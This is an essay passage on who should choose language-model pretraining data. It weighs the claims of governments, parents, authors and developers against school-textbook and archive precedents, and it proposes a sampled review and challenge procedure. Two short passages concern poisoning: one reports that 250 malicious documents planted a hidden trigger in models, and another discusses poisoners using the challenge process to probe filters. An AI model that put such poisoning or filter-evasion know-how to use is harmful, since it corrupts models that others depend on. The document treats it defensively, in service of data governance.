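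Gutmann replies that a child belongs to a political community as well as a family, so neither should have exclusive control. A government can pay private schools to teach, but it remains responsible for whether pupils learn to deliberate, just as it would for public safety if it hired a private police force. She would let schools excuse some children from lessons, as long as the exemptions don't make the schools repressive or discriminatory. This is a good reply to parents who claim exclusive control, but it is less likely to satisfy Gilles, because someone who thinks faith should come before criticism won't regard rational deliberation as neutral.

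Gutmann doesn't claim that her approach is neutral. The legal theorist Bruce Ackerman argued that schools should be neutral between ways of life, because adults have no right to treat future citizens as gardeners treat weeds and flowers. Gutmann answers that neutrality would itself impose on citizens who reasonably want schools to teach honesty, tolerance and loyalty. Other liberals want schools to teach citizenship without influencing how pupils live. In a 1995 article summarised by the Diversity Reading List, Gutmann argued that this often leaves no more room for social diversity than her approach does. People use many of the same skills to judge political arguments and to examine their own lives, so a school can hardly teach pupils to do one without the other.

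Neutrality is even harder to achieve in a corpus. Every quality filter favours some text. A developer who used no filter would still get whatever people had published and crawlers had found, which favours some countries over others.

Brighouse (1998), in *Civic Education and Liberal Legitimacy*, also raises a problem for Gutmann's theory. He argues that a liberal state is legitimate only if people consent to it freely. It isn't enough that reasonable people could consent, or even that most people do. A state that won everyone's approval by putting a loyalty drug in the water supply would not be legitimate as a result. Teaching children to believe in the state's values raises a milder version of the same doubt. Gutmann's pupils would learn to reason critically, but Brighouse objects that she doesn't ask schools to have them apply that reasoning to democratic values themselves. He would permit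 civic education only if it included such criticism.

Cantoni and colleagues found that a new politics curriculum made Chinese students trust officials more. This gives some support to the worry that whoever chooses a training corpus could shape the public's opinion of them. If a government chose the text for a model, and voters then asked the model about the government, their approval of the government would be weaker evidence of its merits. The same problem applies to companies, because users who are satisfied with an assistant's account of AI regulation may have learned most of what they know about the subject from the assistant.

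### From pupils to users

A pupil is a person with an interest in what they become, and adults make choices for children who can't yet make them. Whether a model has interests of its own is an open question, but the usual claims to control a corpus are based instead on the interests of users, writers whose work a developer uses or leaves out, and members of the public affected by what users come to believe.

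Because of this difference, parents lose most of their claim to choose a training corpus. Their authority comes from their duty to raise their own child, so it covers whether that child uses a chatbot and perhaps which one the school assigns. It doesn't cover the choice of training text, which also shapes the answers given to adults and other people's children.

The majority's claim also becomes weaker when the readers are adults. Gutmann lets majorities shape schooling while children are learning to govern themselves, but insists that adults have a right to govern themselves without repression. A legislature that picks books for a seventh-grade class is educating children, but if it picked the training text for an assistant used by adults, it would come much closer to deciding what adults may read.

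Gutmann's limits therefore apply to a corpus better than the power they restrain does. A government would violate nonrepression if it removed criticism of itself from training data. Because the principle also binds groups within the state, a company could violate it too if enough people relied on its models. Nondiscrimination needs more adaptation, since it concerns children turned away from school and a filter removes web pages. But a filter that discards far more African American English than White-aligned English, as the C4 blocklist probably did, plausibly denies some people a benefit for irrelevant reasons.

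Elections suit a school district partly because the voters and the people affected are mostly the same, but a model may serve people in many countries. If American voters chose the corpus for an assistant with 500 million users, 100 million of them American, the other 400 million would have no vote. Separate national corpora would give more people a say, but few countries could afford to pretrain a leading model. Some governments would also exclude their critics, as China's standard encourages developers to do.

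The political philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that everyone whose interests a decision might affect should have a say in it. He accepted that this would give nearly everyone a vote on nearly everything. Other philosophers would give a vote only to the people a decision binds, and a company's choice of training text doesn't bind its users. Newspaper editorials also affect readers and their neighbours, yet hardly anyone thinks readers should vote on them.

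The newspaper comparison works badly when a school or benefits office chooses the assistant. Voters then have a much better claim to influence the choice, and they can act on it through a public body that already answers to them.

### Experts, writers and the people described

Data teams can fairly claim authority over technical choices. Penedo and colleagues, for example, could settle by experiment whether to remove duplicates within each web snapshot or across all of them. But "quality" depends on what somebody wants the text for. The people who built OpenAI's filter were clearly skilled, but Gururangan and colleagues found that it was a poor guide to accuracy. A nurse would be a better judge of a page on contraception, and a historian of a page on ancient India, but neither has special knowledge of how much of a corpus should cover those subjects.

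Authors have a clear but narrow claim. They made the text, so they can reasonably refuse to supply it or ask for payment, but this gives them no authority over what others contribute. Their refusal may also come too late. *An archival perspective on pretraining data* (Desai, Pasquetto and colleagues, 2024) describes the Pile, an open corpus that disappeared from its original site after a copyright complaint about a collection of books in it. Researchers still use it widely.

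People may also have an interest in text about them that they didn't write. If most pages about a small religion come from its opponents, a model may repeat the opponents' mistakes. But it is hard to decide who speaks for the group. In California's textbook dispute over ancient India, giving one Hindu organisation a veto would have decided its argument with Dalit groups in advance. It seems safer to let anyone challenge a description and to require an answer based on evidence.

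### Attempts to let more people choose

Desai and colleagues compare pretraining corpora with archives, whose staff help determine what later generations can know about the past. They argue that a small group of people now has similar power over training data and treats its choices largely as engineering. A corpus gains authority from its creators' reputations, from published papers and from other developers' use of it. These may be good reasons for an engineer to trust the corpus, but they don't give an outsider a reason to accept who chose its contents. One of the four corpora that Desai and colleagues compare had a much larger group of creators.

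| Corpus | Who created it | Languages | What they did about offensive text |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebText | OpenAI researchers | English | Used a blocklist |
| The Pile | Volunteers who later formed EleutherAI, a non-profit | English | Mostly documented it |
| ROOTS | More than 1,000 researchers from 60 countries | 59, including programming languages | Removed pages with a high ratio of flagged words, by language |
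| Dolma | Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI | English | Used classifiers and rules suited to each source |

The ROOTS corpus came from BigScience, a year-long collaboration that trained BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, on a French public supercomputer in 2022. Participants selected and documented the sources of about 62% of the text, and fluent speakers helped set the filters for the web pages that made up the rest. Most participants were volunteer researchers, a far more varied group than one company's data team but not a cross-section of the public.

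*Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology* (Jernite, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) proposed a lasting structure for governing language data. Providers would pass text to hosts around the world, and hosts would license it to modellers, who would train on it. Each contract would carry forward the conditions in the one before. If people found that a host held their private information or commercial work without their consent, the host would have to remove it. Modellers might have to fetch a fresh copy at set intervals so that they stopped using deleted text. A stewardship organisation would bring the parties together, offer a standard licence and seek advice from lawyers and advocacy groups, but wouldn't be a party to the contracts itself.

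This design would make it easier to leave a corpus than to get into one. A health clinic could ask a host to delete its page, but would have no similar remedy if a filter had dropped the page. Modellers would still specify the data they wanted, and hosts could decline to hold what a provider offered.

Jernite and colleagues drew their governing values, such as consent and a fair share of benefits, partly from the project's own working documents. They acknowledge that the participants represented only a small part of the world's cultures and that people who write the first standard tend to protect their own interests. To partly address these problems, they draw on human rights treaties, give priority to local knowledge and let later participants revise the values. The paper proposes a design but doesn't test whether hosts and modellers would follow it.

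Desai and colleagues suggest that members of the public could help define toxic or high-quality text, and that developers could build filters from those definitions. This form of participation might suit larger corpora, but they warn that it can add to the burden on groups that existing practices already treat badly.

Anthropic has tried something similar for a model's behaviour. In 2023 it and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a "constitution". This is a list of principles that a model uses during post-training to judge which of two answers is better. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The public's list overlapped by about half with the one Anthropic's staff had written, and placed more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility. Anthropic trained a model on each list. The two models did about equally well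 on language and maths, and the one trained on the public's list showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories.

Anthropic's experiment gives some evidence that ordinary people can write usable principles without making a model less capable. But Anthropic left out statements that divided the participants, including one about putting the needs of marginalised communities first. Leaving them out is a sensible way to find common ground, though it avoids the kind of dispute that textbook boards have to settle. Anthropic also ran the process, moderated the statements and turned them into principles, and nobody voted on the pretraining data. In 2024 the company added one principle from the exercise, on disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

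In 2025, OpenAI ran a related exercise in which about 1,000 people from various countries compared answers to contested questions. It then revised parts of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. This exercise also didn't cover pretraining data.

Recent projects that let outsiders influence pretraining data have mostly given control to the owners of text. The Allen Institute for AI designed FlexOlmo so that an organisation could train a separate module on its own documents without handing them over. In the published experiments, the institute trained the modules itself on stand-ins for private collections, so the results don't show how real owners would use this control. The Swiss AI Initiative let websites opt out of Apertus's training data, but its researchers still chose the data filters and weights. Swiss taxpayers helped pay for the project, but neither they nor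 users abroad chose the corpus. No leading developer seems to have let outsiders decide the filters or weights for its pretraining data.

### The developer's case

Developers can argue that they should choose the corpus because they pay for it. This argument would be stronger if they had commissioned all the text, but they didn't pay most of the people who wrote the web pages in it. Developers have better reasons to keep making the choice themselves.

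One strong objection to a vote on every corpus is the delay. If approval took as long as California's textbook process, a developer would fall behind its competitors. The objection applies much less to general rules, such as a definition of educational value, which a developer can use for several models in a row.

Another reason is trade secrecy, but a company can let a few outsiders examine its secrets under a confidentiality agreement. The security argument is stronger. In 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models of up to 13 billion parameters. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, but an attacker with a more harmful goal would find it easier to get pages into a corpus if every filter were public. That is a good reason to keep some filters secret.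 It doesn't justify hiding a list of swear words or the prompt that defines educational value, and C4's word list and FineWeb-Edu's prompt are already public.

Developers also have to answer for the result. If an assistant gives dangerous medical advice, people will blame the company, which could fairly object if someone else had forced it to train on the text that led to the advice. This supports letting a developer refuse text it considers dangerous and decide whether a model is fit to release. It also gives the developer a duty to explain its choices, for example by telling a clinic which rule it applied when it removed the clinic's page.

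The most serious risk in taking the choice away from developers is that one body might control every model. A public authority could impose one government's preferences on all of them, whereas several companies with different corpora leave users some alternatives. Gutmann's principle of nonrepression is a reason to prefer having several independent bodies choose. But this argument depends on the corpora being different, so developers who use it to defend their independence ought to disclose enough for outsiders to check whether their choices differ.

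## Which of these procedures would work for training data

No group has a strong enough claim to choose a whole training corpus alone, but users, writers and the people described in the text can all reasonably expect a way to object and get an answer. Textbook boards, libraries and courts already have procedures for handling objections, but these rely on facts about books that are often untrue of web pages.

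### What the older procedures take for granted

A parent who objects to a textbook can open it, and a library user can check the catalogue. Some open projects let people search training data in a similar way. The ROOTS corpus has a public search tool, and BigCode's The Stack, a collection of openly licensed computer code for training models, has a lookup page called "Am I in The Stack?". If the health clinic searched such a tool and found nothing, it would learn that its page was missing, but not which rule had removed it.

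In a textbook or library dispute, somebody decided to buy or reject the book. With a corpus, an important result may come from many small choices that nobody considered together. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026) argues that pretraining text has given models less and less need to work out how a document is structured, and that nobody chose this. It attributes the change to a filter that deleted certain lines, a program's default setting and the quiet removal of a set of books. Each step improved the score that developers were watching. But people took each of those steps, so we can still ask who adopted a filter and whether they checked its effects.

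Complainants need standing, a recognised right to bring a complaint. School districts usually give it to parents and residents. Stanford Libraries' *Takedown protocol for sensitive information in Stanford digital collections* is narrower, letting living people ask the university to take down their own private information or that of a child or incapacitated relative. A training corpus has no obvious equivalent of a district's residents, since it may contain text by or about almost anyone.

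Finally, the remedy has to be practical. Once a model has finished training, a developer can't put a page back the way a librarian can return a book to the shelf in a minute.

### Testing the components

The table applies these conditions to seven parts of the older procedures, as they might work for a corpus.

| Component | Can people see what is at issue? | Did someone decide? | Who has standing? | Is the remedy affordable? | Best use |
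|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved list | Yes, if it names sources | Yes | Anyone who proposes a source | Yes, for the next model | A register of sources |
| Elected board | General policy only | Yes | Voters, but not users abroad | Yes, for the next model | Choosing models for public bodies |
| Published selection policy | Yes | Yes | Anyone | Yes | The whole corpus |
| Challenge with reasons | Rules and sources, seldom pages | For rules, but rarely for pages | Anyone affected by a rule | For rules, but not for every page | Rules and sources |
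| Content kept pending review | Yes, if the developer logs changes | Yes | Follows from the challenge | Yes, before training starts | Proposed changes to rules |
| Appeal | Yes, if the first decision gives reasons | Yes | Either side | Yes, once per rule | Disputed decisions on rules |
| Inquiry into motive | Only with internal records | For a rule change, but rarely for a page | Courts and auditors | Expensive | Sudden or unexplained changes |

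An approved list works when a corpus has few sources. *The Common Pile v0.1* has 30, so a committee could examine every one. It would fail for the open web. Common Crawl (2025) reports that it collects several billion new pages a month and knows of more than a trillion it could visit. A committee that had to approve each website before use would favour large, familiar ones, and small clinics' websites would wait years for approval. A list of the sources a developer has used is still worth having, as long as a site doesn't need permission to be on it.

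An elected board passes most of the tests in the table, but no electorate matches a model's users. So a board is better suited to choosing an assistant for a school district or benefits office.

A published selection policy is the easiest component to transfer. It takes little effort, applies to a corpus of any size, and gives people who complain later something to cite. The policy has to be specific enough to rule something out, so "we use high-quality data" would be useless. If the policy said "we don't remove a page for discussing sexual health unless it is pornographic," the clinic could show that a blocklist had broken it.

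Libraries keep challenged material available during a review, but that practice needs some adjustment for training data. The Rockefeller Archive Center's *Takedown Policy* instead has staff withdraw material from public view while they investigate privacy or copyright disputes. An archive can restore a document later with little harm, but a model won't learn from a page that is missing when it is trained. The safest default is to keep the developer's existing rules until someone decides the challenge, with exceptions for private information, legal claims and dangerous material. This default favours the developer's original choices, including bad blocklists, so decisions need a deadline.

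An inquiry into motive makes sense when somebody suddenly adds a newspaper to an exclusion list, but little sense when a page scored 2.9 on a quality classifier with a cut-off of 3. Courts may also protect people who make a rule from questions they would have to answer if they were applying it. For most filters, it is more useful to ask whether the reason given for the rule is true, as Japan's Supreme Court did with the passage on Unit 731. If a developer says that a filter removes pornography, a reviewer can check what it removes without knowing anyone's motives.

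### Reviewing rules instead of pages

A corpus of 10 trillion tokens would have 10 billion documents if they averaged 1,000 tokens each. If people challenged one document in a million, a committee that heard 200 cases a year would need 50 years to rule on all 10,000. Rulings on so small a share of the corpus would probably have no measurable effect on any model.

Reviewers therefore have to examine sources and filter rules instead of individual documents. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can work. The study collected pages from 10.3 million websites that had an "about" page and used what the owners said about themselves to sort the sites by subject, occupation and region. It then ran ten filters, rebuilt from published descriptions, on the pages.

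One set of rules, from Google DeepMind's Gopher model, checks features such as length, repetition and common words. It removed 47% of pages from sites about women's fashion and 19% from sites about law. Among individuals, jewellery designers lost 42% of their pages and counsellors 16%. Removal rates varied much less by region, with 31% of pages removed for eastern Asia and 26% for northern Europe.

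A gap like this justifies a closer look but doesn't prove unfairness. Lucy and colleagues read some of the pages from heavily filtered subjects and found many product lists that had probably been mostly pictures originally. A model that learns from text may lose little without them. The study left out race and gender because few people state them on such pages, which leaves some of the most contested questions about filters open.

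To find out how often a rule removes pages it shouldn't, reviewers can read a random sample. Let *p* be the true share of wrong removals and *e* the margin of error they will accept. For 95% confidence they need about

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *e*²

documents. The product *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when *p* is one half, so that value gives a sample big enough for any *p*. With *e* at 3 percentage points, *n* is 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.0009, or about 1,070. The same number will do whether the filter removed a million pages or a billion. If two people read every page and take two minutes each, the work comes to about 71 hours.

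The filter in the earlier example caught 99% of unlawful pages but wrongly flagged 2% of lawful ones. In a sample of 1,070 pages that it removed, reviewers would find about 1,020 that should have stayed, so they would almost certainly notice the problem.

Sampling has limits that a challenger or a developer could exploit. If 1% of the removed pages concern gender identity, the sample will contain about 11 of them, and the margin of error for that subject will be roughly 30 percentage points. A dispute about one subject needs a sample of 1,070 pages on that subject.

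Reviewers also can't find the bad pages a filter missed by sampling the pages it removed. In the same example, a billion-page collection would still contain 10,000 unlawful pages after filtering. A random sample of 1,070 of the remaining pages would have only about a 1% chance of including one, so reviewers have to search for rare dangers deliberately.

The developer must also keep what it removed, or at least a list of it, and must finalize that list before someone else picks the sample. Keeping the data is feasible for at least one large project. The Turing Way, an online handbook on research practice, reports that BigCode published 6.4 terabytes of processed code and kept the original 102 terabytes for its own stewards, partly so they could search it in response to later requests.

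Readers will disagree about some pages, as did the two students who checked filters for Stranisci and colleagues, so the result should include how often readers disagree. If they can't agree on a third of the pages, the policy is probably too vague, and rewriting it would help more than reading another thousand pages.

### What a successful challenger could get

Retraining from the beginning is the most complete remedy but usually the least reasonable. Tice and colleagues needed about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip for each of their 6.9-billion-parameter models. The computing needed grows roughly with the number of parameters times the amount of text, so a model with ten times the parameters and twenty times the text would need about 4 million hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, that is $8 million, and the developer would also have to repeat post-training and safety tests. A developer might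 have to pay this if it had trained on something truly dangerous, but not if a filter had merely removed too many pages about fashion.

Missing text could be restored with less compute by adding it near the end of pretraining. Tice and colleagues found that documents added in the last 1% of pretraining had most of the effect of documents spread throughout. This method could restore wrongly excluded health advice to a model still in training, but it can't remove anything, and nobody has shown that it works equally well for every kind of text.

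For most disputes, the best remedy is to require the developer to make the correction in the next model. The Turing Way reports that BigCode planned to update its code collection every three months so that people's removal requests would apply to the next version. A similar rule could require a developer to apply each decision to every pretraining run that starts more than 30 days later. The weakness is that people would keep using the old model in the meantime, but developers now replace their models often, so the delay would usually be much shorter than the wait for a new textbook.

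Corrections also have to reach other people's copies. Desai and colleagues describe BookCorpus, a collection of books that researchers made for one project and Google later used to train a well-known language model. Its creators stopped distributing it, but versions are still available elsewhere. Common Crawl now publishes every legal opt-out request it receives, because many users of its archive didn't know about these requests. A developer could likewise publish corrections to a filter that others have copied.

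Archivists whose old collections contain racist language often consult experts and members of the groups concerned, then mark or annotate the material instead of destroying it. A developer could similarly label a document's source during training, but it would have to test whether the model learned to treat the text differently. For the model already in use, the developer could at least publish a notice of the known gap.

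### One workable procedure

Archives are a better guide than libraries to organising data selection, because archivists routinely receive more material than they can read. *Lessons from Archives* (Jo and Gebru, 2020) describes how the Hoover Archives at Stanford selects material in four layers. Committees set the top two, and professional staff handle the rest. The table adapts these layers to a training corpus.

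| Layer | What archivists decide | Equivalent for a corpus | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission | Which subjects the archive exists to document | What the model is for and whom it should serve | The developer, after public comment |
| Collection policy | What to collect, what to leave out and where to look | Kinds of source, grounds for exclusion, the meaning of "quality", limits on weights | A panel of staff and outsiders |
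| Appraisal | Whether a particular collection is worth taking | Each source and filter, tested on a sample | The data team |
| Processing | Which folders or documents to discard | Individual pages | Software, with staff for private information |

Jo and Gebru draft a sample mission statement for WebText, the pages linked from Reddit that OpenAI used for GPT-2. It states where the text came from and that it was meant for research, not commercial use. They also write one for a companion dataset of English from people who seldom write online, with attention to age, class, education and immigration status. Once a developer states whom a corpus is for, anyone can point out who is missing from it.

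The panel needs members who don't depend on the developer. *Data Governance in Open Source AI* (Tarkowski, 2025) argues that the present system often puts developers' needs ahead of those of contributors and affected communities. One plausible panel would have three members of the developer's staff, three specialists nominated by universities and library associations, and three users drawn by lot from different countries. All nine would serve fixed terms and disclose their funding before joining.

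The panel also needs reliable records. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a running log of technical events and human decisions. For pretraining, the log would record where each part of the corpus came from, the filtering policies, each resulting version of the data, and any exception for a particular source. Every approval or exception would have a named owner and a reason. An entry might record that an engineer added a word to a blocklist on March 3, who approved the change, why, and how many pages it removed.

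The log is hard to alter secretly because the software computes each entry's fingerprint from the entry itself and the previous fingerprint. Changing an old entry therefore changes every fingerprint from that point on. A developer could still recalculate them all, so an outside body should hold dated copies of the fingerprints.

Ojewale and colleagues built a small working version for fine-tuning and deployment, but they haven't tested it on a company's pretraining pipeline. They also acknowledge that a log shows the order of events, not their causes. If a log shows that a developer added a word to a blocklist the day after a senator complained, investigators have good reason to ask whether the complaint led to the change, but they would still need emails or testimony to find out. A log also can't help if staff never enter a decision or always give "quality" as the reason.

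With the policy and the log in place, a challenge could run as follows.

1. A challenger names a rule or source, the part of the policy it breaks and 20 example pages. Anyone may do this, including people who want text added. Staff merge challenges to the same rule into one case.
2. The data team replies within 30 days. It gives the reason recorded when it adopted the rule and the results of any tests.
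3. If the challenger is still dissatisfied, the panel has independent readers judge 1,070 of the affected pages against the policy, without knowing who complained.
4. The panel publishes its decision, the error rate and its reasons, including those of any members who disagree. The existing rule stays in force until then.
5. Either side may appeal once, to people who took no part in the decision, on the ground that the panel misread the policy or the evidence.
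6. The developer applies the result to its next pretraining run. It can refuse only for safety or legal reasons, which it must publish.

At 71 hours of reading per case, 40 cases a year would take about 2,840 hours, or the work of two full-time readers. Large developers could easily afford this. Smaller ones could share the cost through a consortium, as libraries do when they buy expensive journals. However, Jo and Gebru note that members have criticised library consortia for bureaucracy and unequal power. Developers would do better to share readers and software than a panel, because a common panel would impose the same choices on every model.

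Jo and Gebru also concede that selective collecting gives archivists more power and may invite political influence. They argue that several layers of people are still safer than one engineer working alone. This is true only if the layers are independent, which they weren't in Escambia County. A developer could overrule the panel by calling every unwelcome decision a safety matter, so the developer has to publish its refusals.

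### A demand to drop state media

Suppose a human rights group asks a developer to exclude all state media, because research has shown that scripted Chinese news articles can make a model's answers more favourable to China's government. The group has good evidence of harm, but its proposed rule is too broad and too narrow. "State media" could include the BBC, which is publicly owned and was among the largest sources of Reddit-linked pages. A ban would also remove ordinary reporting and the text people rely on to find out what a government has said.

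Meanwhile, most of the scripted text would stay, since Waight and colleagues found it mainly on sites that such a ban wouldn't cover.

The panel could instead ask whether the policy lets one organisation gain extra weight by having the same text copied across many sites. If it doesn't, the developer could search for scripted passages and keep only a few copies of each. In the worst case Waight and colleagues found, a cap that removed nine-tenths of the matching documents would cut those documents' share from 24% to about 3%. The cap would have to count copies across all the web snapshots, not just within each one.

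Readers would check a sample of the matches to make sure they were scripted and not quotations. The developer could also train two small models, one with the cap and one without, and compare their answers in Chinese. The same cap should apply to a company's press releases or an American agency's announcements. It would also catch news agency stories, but little would be lost, since hundreds of copies of a story contain no more information than one.

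The group would therefore get a rule against mass copying instead of the ban it asked for. The rule wouldn't catch propaganda reworded for each site. As AI makes such rewording cheaper, developers will need other tests.

### A demand to drop pages on gender identity

Suppose a parents' group then asks the same developer to exclude pages about gender identity, arguing that they could harm children. It proposes adding "transgender" and several related words to the blocklist. Under the procedure, the group must say which part of the policy these pages break. If the policy lets the developer remove pornography but not whole subjects, the group can challenge pornographic pages that the current filter misses, but it can't have the subject removed.

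A test of the proposed words would probably show that blocking them also removes medical advice, court rulings, news reports and articles by people who share the group's views. A blocklist can't distinguish a page that recommends a treatment from one that warns against it, so the group might lose more of its own writing than it expected.

The parents may still have a reasonable complaint. If they suspect that the filters discard critical pages more often than supportive ones, the panel should order a separate sample of pages on gender identity and compare the removal rates of the two kinds. The people who read the sample should hold a range of opinions on the subject. If the gap is large and the pages are otherwise similar, the developer should correct the filter.

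The health clinic could use the same route to challenge a blocklist that had removed its page. An advocacy group that asked the developer to remove hostile pages about transgender people would also have to cite the policy. Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024) note in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* that a model may need to be trained on racist text to recognise and counter racism. The same is probably true of other kinds of abuse.

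The human rights group got part of what it wanted and the parents didn't, because the group showed that one organisation had made many copies of its own text, while the parents objected to a subject. Some people will say that this outcome favours one side, but the cap would also apply if an organisation on either side of the gender debate copied a script onto thousands of sites. Parents who want an assistant that avoids the subject with young children can ask the school that chooses it, or the developer's post-training team, without changing what every adult's model learns.

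### Objections

Organised groups would use the procedure, and they could have AI models write thousands of complaints. Merging complaints about the same rule makes their number almost irrelevant, because a thousand complaints about one blocklist become one case. The panel could also refuse to reopen a decision for two years without new evidence, much as Texas lets trustees do with library books. A well-funded group would still write better challenges than a small clinic, so staff should help people who can identify a problem but not the rule that caused it.

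BigCode's experience is somewhat reassuring about the volume of requests. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / bigcode-project issue stats*, an automated count, lists 1,664 entries in one of BigCode's public opt-out queues. Entries across all of BigCode's projects took about two months to close on average. But the opt-out requests came mostly from programmers asking about their own code. A dispute over religion or gender would attract many more people, and removing their own work wouldn't satisfy them.

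Trade secrets don't have to prevent a review. Hausenloy and colleagues propose that developers of the largest models report their training datasets confidentially to a government auditor. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that a company could publish signed summaries and fingerprints of its records, so that an auditor can confirm a document is genuine without the company making it public. The public would see the policy, the error rate and the reasons for a decision, while the panel would see the code under a confidentiality agreement. An independent auditor seems safer than a government one for disputes about political content, because officials with access to the whole corpus might be tempted to search it for their critics.

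Data poisoners, who plant malicious pages on the web, might use the challenge process to learn which pages get past the developer's filters. The developer should therefore keep its security filters private and not reveal whether they removed a particular page. It can still let vetted reviewers sample what those filters remove. This secrecy should cover only filters whose purpose is security, since otherwise a developer could avoid disclosure by calling its whole pipeline a security measure.

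Hazardous material is harder, because publishing a list of excluded documents would guide people to the most dangerous ones. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that authors put a random string of characters in such documents and register it privately with a regulator, which would tell developers to discard any page containing it. This could work for a careful laboratory, but it would not stop an author who wants the information to spread, and anyone who copied the text could delete the string.

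A private register could also become a secret blocklist. If a regulator added strings from a newspaper's pages, the developer would remove them without knowing why. Reviewers with security clearance should therefore sample the registered documents and publish how many there are, what broad risks they pose and how many didn't belong on the register. They can accept a higher error rate in a filter for such material than in one for swear words.
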